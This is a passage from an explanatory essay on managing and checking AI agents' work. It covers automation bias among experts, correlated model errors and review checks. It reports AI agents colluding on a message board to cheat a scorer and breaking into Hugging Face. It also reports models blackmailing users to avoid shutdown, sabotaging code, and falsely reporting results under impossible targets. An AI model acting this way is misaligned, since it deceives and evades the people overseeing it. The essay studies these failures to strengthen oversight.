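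Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reasoning about the grader from reward hacking. A model may have learned a narrow habit, such as marking a program's difficult checks to be skipped, without reasoning about who is grading it. That habit is likely to appear whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a model that reasons about the grader may behave perfectly under observation. Managers know both types of behaviour in people, and know that surprise inspections are better than announced ones at catching those who behave well only when watched.

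A serious example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

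The agents tried hard to make their cheating look legitimate, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They mistakenly worried that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. A manager who found that an employee had altered his records would assume he was hiding something from her. That assumption would have misled her here, but anyone who has seen staff manipulate a sales target would have recognised the agents' concern with their score. The reasons the agents gave may also be incomplete, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does.

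The agent that started the message board had first decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Managers learn early that an impossible target encourages false reporting, and developers seem to be learning the same about AI. Anthropic has since added a pre-release test in which the task has no permitted solution. The logistics manager can apply the lesson to her own requests. If she tells the agent to find savings of 15% at a site that can't yield more than 8%, she makes it more likely that the agent will report false savings to make up the difference.

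### Expecting an AI to share your priorities

A manager can use an agent's incentives to judge what to be suspicious of, but she also has to predict what it will do when a decision is a matter of preference. An experiment by He and colleagues on predicting GPT-4o's choices, with 300 American participants, gives some idea of how far off people can be. These are some of the average choices and predictions.

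| Decision | What people chose | What they expected GPT-4o to choose | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |

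In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. GPT-4o cooperated only about a tenth of the time, even though it gave away half its tokens when it could share them. Calling it either cautious or bold would also lead to a wrong prediction about one of its two bets. It risked much less than people did on the first, which returns 5% on average, and more than they did on the second, which returns 25%.

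He and colleagues scored the average predictions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with people's choices) to 1 (a perfect match with the AI's choices), and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens than average, out of 100, expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more than other participants expected. They projected their preferences onto other people to a similar extent.

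He and colleagues use a simple model to show how this could make a better AI more harmful. Suppose that a manager who follows her usual policy without looking into a decision is typically wrong by 10 units, while an AI would be wrong by 70. If she perceives only 15% of the gap between the AI's choices and the right ones, she expects it to be wrong by 10.5 and keeps the decision herself. A new version would be wrong by 60. She expects it to be wrong by 9, so she hands over the decision, and the error rises from 10 units to 60. The numbers are invented, but 15% is near the middle of the range that He and colleagues measured.

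GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, so today's agents may choose quite differently. But a manager who always protects her delivery times might still not think to tell the agent that they matter more than rent, because it is obvious to her.

### Human motives from human text

Since language models learn from human writing, they may have picked up human motives as well as grammar. If so, a manager could reason about a model's pride, fear and gratitude much as she does about her staff's. There is some evidence that they did. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, found that familiar persuasion techniques made GPT-4o-mini more likely to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and they call such responses "parahuman". Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user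 to avoid a shutdown.

Blackmail to avoid a shutdown looks a lot like fear of dismissal, but even if the model has something to lose, that isn't enough for the stakes argument. For the citation to count as evidence, the model would have to expect that an invented source could lead to its shutdown, and that expectation would have to affect it whenever it writes a citation. Those experiments gave the model a shutdown to avoid, whereas a request for a report on a warehouse normally doesn't mention one.

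The manager could threaten the agent in her instructions, or promise it a tip. An employee responds to a bonus because he expects to receive the money, and he'll stop responding if it never arrives. The agent will never receive the tip, so any effect has to come from how it learned in training to continue such text. She can't predict the size or even the direction of that effect from how people respond to bonuses.

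In He and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave away far more than people did and cooperated far less, although it had learned from human text too. This also counts against the idea that models simply inherit human motives. Not all the failures look selfish, either. Lynch and colleagues' newer cases include models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud, but also models that coached whistleblowers, which a manager who looked only for self-interest might not anticipate.

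Training on human text may well explain why flattery and persuasion work on models, and a manager's instincts about both are probably worth keeping. But later training can change what a model responds to. It made o3 more responsive to graders, while o3's responses to other authorities changed much less. Managers need to know more about the scoring when scored tasks make up more of a model's training.

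## Whether experienced reviewers catch wrong AI output

The logistics manager has good reason to be suspicious of parts of the agent's report, such as a source nobody has looked up or a saving that exactly matches the target she set. Researchers can test whether suspicion like hers works by planting mistakes and measuring a reviewer's catch rate, the share of faulty outputs the reviewer identifies as faulty. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, so researchers also need the false rejection rate, the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects.

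Experts usually catch more AI mistakes than novices. But they sometimes let a mistake stand when they think an AI made it, even though they would have corrected the same mistake if a colleague had made it. They are also bad at telling when they have missed something.

### Experts and novices

In the best-known comparison, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

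| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the most experienced radiologists did hardly better than beginners. When it was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as beginners, but still misread over half the mammograms. They had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), in which Dratsch said he was surprised that the wrong suggestions had affected them too.

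These figures also show how experience could look less valuable as AI improves. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the main set, the very experienced radiologists would be right about 71% of the time and the beginners about 62%. If only 3% of suggestions were wrong and each group responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, the gap would shrink from almost 10 percentage points to about 3. An employer who looked only at average accuracy would then see little reason to pay for experienced radiologists, even though they would still be more than twice as likely as beginners to be right when the AI was wrong.

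The mammogram study had only five very experienced readers. It also can't show how anyone would have done alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes unaided readings, but from only nine readers. Among scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

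Unlike a false mark, an omission doesn't show the reader where to look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study in which ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When the tool had missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. When it had flagged healthy scans, readers correctly cleared 39% of them with the tool, compared with 21% without it. The missing lease penalty is also an omission, and nothing in the agent's report marks where it should have been.

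In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Those with the faulty recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. The trial did not compare junior with senior doctors, but it shows that professional knowledge and a course on AI are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

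Fortune (2026) reports that experts are no less likely than anyone else to be fooled, pointing to AI-invented citations in biomedical papers and a catalogue of similar errors in legal work. These examples show that experts sometimes miss AI errors, but not that they miss them as often as novices do, because nobody records the invented citations that experts delete before publication. The radiology experiments, which count both the errors reviewers catch and those they miss, suggest that experience helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

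### One mistake, two labels

The radiologists might have followed a colleague's wrong suggestions as readily as the AI's, especially after seeing the colleague get the first ten right. To find out whether people treat AI mistakes differently from human ones, researchers need to show them the same mistake and change only whether it is attributed to an AI or a person.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a wrong mark. The teachers had taught for about 20 years on average. Each saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10, and then gave their own mark. Some were told that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient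 version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The error was about 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% (0.30 points) larger after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the error was about 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

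Teachers left much of the error in place whether the mark was attributed to an AI or to a colleague. When a harsh mark attributed to a colleague was 3 points too low, they corrected only a little over half of the error on average, even with a list showing which answers were right. When the mark was attributed to an AI, 1.59 points of error remained, and the AI label accounted for less than a fifth of that. Experts' failure to correct each other may therefore be nearly as serious a concern as their failure to correct an AI.

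To find out why the label mattered, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers afterwards to rate the grader's ability, fairness, intentions, responsibility and reasoning. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through these perceptions. For perceived ability, they multiplied the label's effect on it by its effect on the remaining error. For harsh marks, this came to 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%. Perceived responsibility accounted for almost half. The two shares total more than 100% because they overlap and the researchers estimated them separately. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence but don't give a lenient AI the same credit.

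This explanation is appealing but shaky. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive because teachers rated the grader after giving their own marks, so someone who had kept a harsh mark may have rated the grader highly to justify it. The article also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, although the difference was smaller for harsh marks. If the AI label made the grader look less competent, it is hard to see how perceived competence could explain why teachers deferred to it more.

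Years of teaching made no significant difference to the label's effect. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and close to zero among those who were older, had only a first degree or felt less confident. Some of these estimates overlap, so the groups may not really differ. Older teachers also tend to have taught for longer, so if age protected teachers from the effect, it should probably have been somewhat weaker among those with more years of teaching too.

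### Confidence after a missed fault

An expert who knew which of her approvals were doubtful could recheck them, so the faults she missed at first would do less harm. That requires good calibration, meaning that her confidence closely matches how often she is right.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people aged 19 to 35, who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, a faulty one that failed the automatic checks, and a faulty one that passed them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the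 total wasn't zero.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their programs had actually performed, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. Their confidence barely changed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated tasks where the silent fault remained. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the fault and 4.12 when they had not.

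How thoroughly people thought they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught a fault. The sixteen participants who caught one silent fault but missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. The ratings were less useful for comparing different people, because those who generally claimed to be thorough did not necessarily check more thoroughly. The logistics manager might therefore learn more by asking herself whether she checked this report as carefully as usual than by asking how sure she feels.

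Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager would have learned little about whose work to recheck by asking staff how sure they were. None of the participants had decades of experience, and the share who fixed the fault ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

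Experienced professionals don't seem to have much more insight than novices into what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

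Feedback should eventually correct this, but following an AI's advice can prevent people from getting the feedback they need. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

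The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, but they gave 51 for the less sensitive group and 69.5 for the highly sensitive one. They had left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to see how many would have recovered without the drug. Similarly, if the manager closes every warehouse the agent recommends closing, she will never find out how those sites would have done had they stayed open.

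### Skill at the work and skill with AI

Some experts struggle to tell when to defer to an AI, even on questions they are good at. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and played with AI teammates that other people had built. On one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw suggestions from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer.

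Players and AIs together reached the right final answer 82% of the time, compared with 43% for the players' first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen AI. Players rarely dropped a right answer for a wrong one. With practice, teams also got better at choosing between the two AIs when they disagreed and one was right, picking the right one 27% of the time in early rounds and 75% by the end.

But the best trivia teams were not the best at using AI. One strong team was too slow to accept its suggestions, one weak team was too quick, and teams of middling skill struck the best balance. Nine teams are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two skills. The pattern is plausible, though, because players who know a lot are better at spotting wrong suggestions but also more inclined to back their own wrong answers. Teams were more likely to stick with a wrong answer when one AI agreed with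 it, and in those cases they failed to switch to an available right answer 64.5% of the time. A manager who asks two agents for a second opinion should therefore be careful about treating agreement from one of them as confirmation.

*Beyond Black Boxes* reports more encouraging results on experience. In the study, 976 managers developed a strategy for a business problem. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4o through an ordinary chat window, and a third used Aristotle, a system of three AI assistants that guided managers through stating and testing a theory of how the business would create value. On average, both kinds of AI raised managers' confidence, but only GPT-4o improved the quality of their strategies, as rated by experts, and the improvement was modest.

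Aristotle improved experienced managers' strategies without inflating their confidence. Highly educated participants, such as those with PhDs, became more confident in their strategies but didn't produce better ones. The study therefore supports the idea that practical experience teaches people something about using AI that formal education doesn't. However, it measured the quality of the managers' own strategies and didn't test whether they could find planted errors. The benefit also may not appear when an agent delivers a finished report, because Aristotle was designed to make managers set out their reasoning.

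### Cross-questioning the agent

A manager who doubts a report usually questions its author. In Weidmann and colleagues' puzzles, good leaders asked their AI followers many questions, but the clues there were reliable. Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied what happens when professionals challenge an AI's analysis, in a study that involved 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). Stackpole writes that when the consultants challenged the model, its replies defended the analysis more forcefully instead of reassessing it, with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the replies also contained large amounts of data and analysis that users hadn't requested. Lifshitz told MIT Sloan that this undermines the idea of relying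 on a human to check the AI.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, is unconvinced by the study. He points out that it used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that its business problem had a correct answer. A student might also defend his analysis against a professor's criticism, and could be right to. If the problem had no correct answer, the study can't show how often the model's responses persuaded people to accept a wrong one.

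Cross-questioning can fail even if the model isn't manipulative, because the manager learns something from a firm reply only if right answers get firm replies more often than wrong ones do. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that her junior colleague's figure for the lease is right. From long experience, she knows that he stands by a right figure 90% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. If he stands by it, the chance that he is right rises to:

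(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 84%

If the agent defends its figure 95% of the time whether or not the figure is right, a firm defence leaves the chance that it is right at 70%. An apology also leaves the chance at 70% if it comes from a model that backs down whenever anyone objects. A long, well-argued defence may still make the manager feel more certain, since she is used to hearing good arguments from people who know what they are talking about.

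Asking how the agent reached its answer can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who checked a web-browsing agent's work. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. A sensible method is decent evidence that a person's result is right, but an agent can follow one and still overlook something on a web page. The researchers then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

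Questions are more useful when the manager can check the answer without relying on the agent. If she asks which clause of the lease sets the penalty for leaving early, she can open the lease and read it. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to check its own code, but this often failed to expose the fault. One participant noticed, without asking the agent, that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, then tried it and found that the program failed.

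### How a fault gets past an expert

To catch a fault, a reviewer has to examine the right thing, recognise that it is wrong and act on what she has seen. Her catch rate is therefore roughly:

chance of examining it × chance of recognising it × chance of acting on it

Experience mainly improves the chance of recognising a fault. Suppose the logistics manager recognises 90% of the faults she examines, a new analyst recognises 50%, and both always act on what they find. Suppose also that each examines the relevant part of a colleague's report 80% of the time but of an agent's report only 40% of the time, because the agent's smooth prose gives them less reason to stop and check. The manager would catch 72% of her colleague's faults and 36% of the agent's, while the analyst would catch 40% and 20%. The manager would still catch far more of the agent's faults than the analyst would, but only half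 the share she catches in her colleague's work. This invented example shows how the radiologists' results and the teachers' can both be right.

Kahneman and Klein link confidence to how well the available information fits together, which may be why it is a poor guide. A manager who checks the freight costs in a report and finds them sound feels sure of the report. Her confidence is justified for the freight costs, but a lease penalty she never thought about does nothing to reduce it.

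Dissanayake and colleagues recorded results for 71 tasks with a silent fault. In 65 of them, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But participants examined a risk relevant to the task in only 40 of the 71, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They then recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults without checking a relevant risk. Participants most often missed faults because they checked the wrong things, such as an example they already knew would work. They recognised far more of the faults in the second round than in the first, though they were no more likely to do extra checks.

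Reviewers may also judge a case correctly and still follow wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors who classified breast images and then decided on treatment or follow-up. When the doctor had classified the image correctly but the AI's estimate was wrong, 19% of these decisions still changed to match the AI's estimate. A manager could likewise notice that a saving looks too high but approve the closure anyway because the rest of the report seems thorough.

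Reviewers also miss some faults, however carefully they look, because they don't know enough to spot them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared answers from members of the public with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The model got 31% of the questions wrong, and people answered fewer than three in ten of those correctly. On questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers improved their accuracy, mainly because they adopted right answers rather than rejecting wrong ones. An expert would recognise many more mistakes in her own field. The manager's thirty years in freight are therefore most useful for checking the agent's work on freight, and least useful if its report depends on tax law.

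Recent failures may also affect how closely people check AI output. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the real difference could be much smaller. But if a single success is enough to make reviewers relax, even experienced managers will have fewer reminders to look for what is missing when an agent is more reliable.

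## Whether checks built for human organisations work on AI

A reviewer can become less careful after a run of good reports, so a company can use more than one. The logistics manager's report would normally go to a colleague in finance for a second reading, then to a director for a signature, and perhaps to a committee. If these checks work as well on an AI agent's reports as on a person's, it matters less that the manager sometimes misses a fault.

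Each check exists because people fail in a particular way. On Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Rotation is still useful with AI agents because the people who approve their work get bored, even though the agents don't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve, and recommends rotating the overseers.

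### Second readers

A second reader guards against lapses of attention and gaps in one person's knowledge. How much this helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same things. Suppose that the manager and her colleague in finance each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is:

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

If the colleague misses 60% of the faults that the manager missed, it is:

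0.20 × 0.60 = 12%

The colleague is equally good in both cases, but three times as many faults get through in the second.

Giving the second reading to another AI costs almost nothing, and that AI won't be tired, but it may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. If the manager asks two agents for the lease penalty, getting the same wrong answer from both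 is worse than getting different answers, which would at least warn her of a mistake.

These figures don't show how often one model goes wrong on the questions that another gets wrong, which is what the two-reader calculation needs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with models that had to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, this means that the chance of the second being wrong when the first is wrong is about:

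0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 = 60%

So the more pessimistic version of the example is realistic for these models. Choosing a different supplier may not help much either. In a wider comparison, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google Gemini models did.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When the official answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same question, which makes their errors look correlated. An 8% error rate on 400 pairs of answers is only 32 errors, so a dozen bad labels could account for much of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would matter less.

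A less accurate model can sometimes be better at checking a leading model's work than another leading model. Small models that anyone can download were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of the leading models. On these figures, two leading models would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, and a leading model and a small one in about 3.6%. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for the two leading models, and somebody would have to settle every disagreement.

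Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that people would never tolerate. This should catch mistakes the model makes only occasionally, but it won't supply knowledge the model lacks. Even when Hossain and colleagues trained two small models separately from the same starting model, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models.

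The manager may therefore be a more useful second reader than another leading model, because she learned about freight in a different way. To keep that advantage, she should form her own view before seeing the AI's verdict, since reviewers who see a wrong suggestion first often follow it.

### Committees

A committee guards against one member's bias or bad judgement by letting the others outvote him. The Marquis de Condorcet made the mathematical case for this in 1785. If each member is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the committee grows.

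Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent voters would provide as much information as the panel. For *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is:

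*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. Adding more similar models to the panel could never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. A manager who sees nine models endorse a closure should be somewhat reassured, but far less than she would be by nine independent opinions.

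Human committees also fall short of Condorcet's ideal. The comparable figure for people was 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across the three tests, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison probably favours people, because a human majority decided which answers were correct. Several of Kohli's models are old, but the newer ones that Hossain and colleagues tested shared even more of their errors.

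Making a panel of AI models more varied doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

### Named responsibility

Adding people to a group can also make each member less likely to take responsibility. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are slower to help in an emergency when they think others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and organisations try to prevent it by making one named person answerable for the result.

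AI agents seem to share this weakness. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could do both, and the agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money. In some runs, one agent did the whole job, while in others a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

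The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for the older Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in a team on one task, will behave well in a team on another task.

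Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the assembled program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

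Several remedies that a manager might try first were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't solve the problem either.

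The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a document setting out safety goals for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15, though neither worked as consistently across models. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own part of the work, but it did little to make them test more or notice more harm.

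A manager with long experience would recognise both the failure and the remedy, but the cause may be different. An employee might keep quiet about a fault in a colleague's work to avoid a quarrel. Srinivasan and colleagues think the agents kept to their own tasks because training teaches them to follow instructions closely. A human safety lead also knows he will take the blame for a disaster, whereas the agent had only an instruction and the authority to carry it out, so that authority may matter more for an agent than the title of safety lead.

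The study covered only Anthropic's models, and it treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as correct. The teams' programs missed more cases but spent less. A missed case in this task meant a death, but a company might accept that trade in some other kinds of work.

Separation of duties is harder to apply to AI. When one employee orders goods and another approves the payment, a thief needs an accomplice, and either of them could expose the other. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 found hundreds of accomplices on a shared message board. Giving the two jobs to two copies of the same agent may therefore protect a company much less than giving them to two employees.

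### Signing off

Requiring a director to sign a report guards against carelessness, because she will have to answer for it and so has a reason to read it first. An AI agent that writes such a report has no reputation to lose, so her signature can improve its work only if she checks it.

American courts have continued to hold the signer responsible. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court held a government lawyer responsible for invented quotations in a brief that he had drafted with AI and failed to verify. The court ruled that he was responsible for the authorities he cited, however they got into the brief. But signers don't always have time to check what they are responsible for. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a filing at the last minute but still took responsibility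 for its AI-generated errors. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

A more elaborate set of checks failed in April 2026 at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's most profitable law firms. The firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors in a motion (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that didn't exist. Before using AI, the firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm's office manual also required them to check every AI-supplied citation independently.

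Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the apology, wrote that the firm had not followed its AI policies when preparing the motion. The firm's general process for reviewing citations also missed the errors. Dietderich did not say who carried out the review or why it failed, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer trusted the AI, ran out of time or never looked up the cases.

The review also missed other errors that Dietderich attributed at least partly to manual mistakes. The corrections to the motion cover 21 paragraphs, and many of them change little more than a page number. The incident is weak evidence that checks designed for people fail on AI in particular, because the review seems to have missed people's mistakes too. It does show that an invented case can go unnoticed even with a policy, compulsory training and a second review in place.

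The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. It had a reason to look up the citations, since its clients stood to gain if any were wrong. This check depends on what the reader has to gain, so it should work whether a person or an AI wrote the document. The logistics manager has no opponent, but she could ask a colleague who opposes closing the warehouse to find the weakest figure in the report.

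Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, writes that a database of such errors grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many came from small firms or people without lawyers, who may have had no second reader. The database can't show how often checks work, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were free of errors.

### When there is too much to read

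All these checks depend on somebody having time to carry them out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that the company accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

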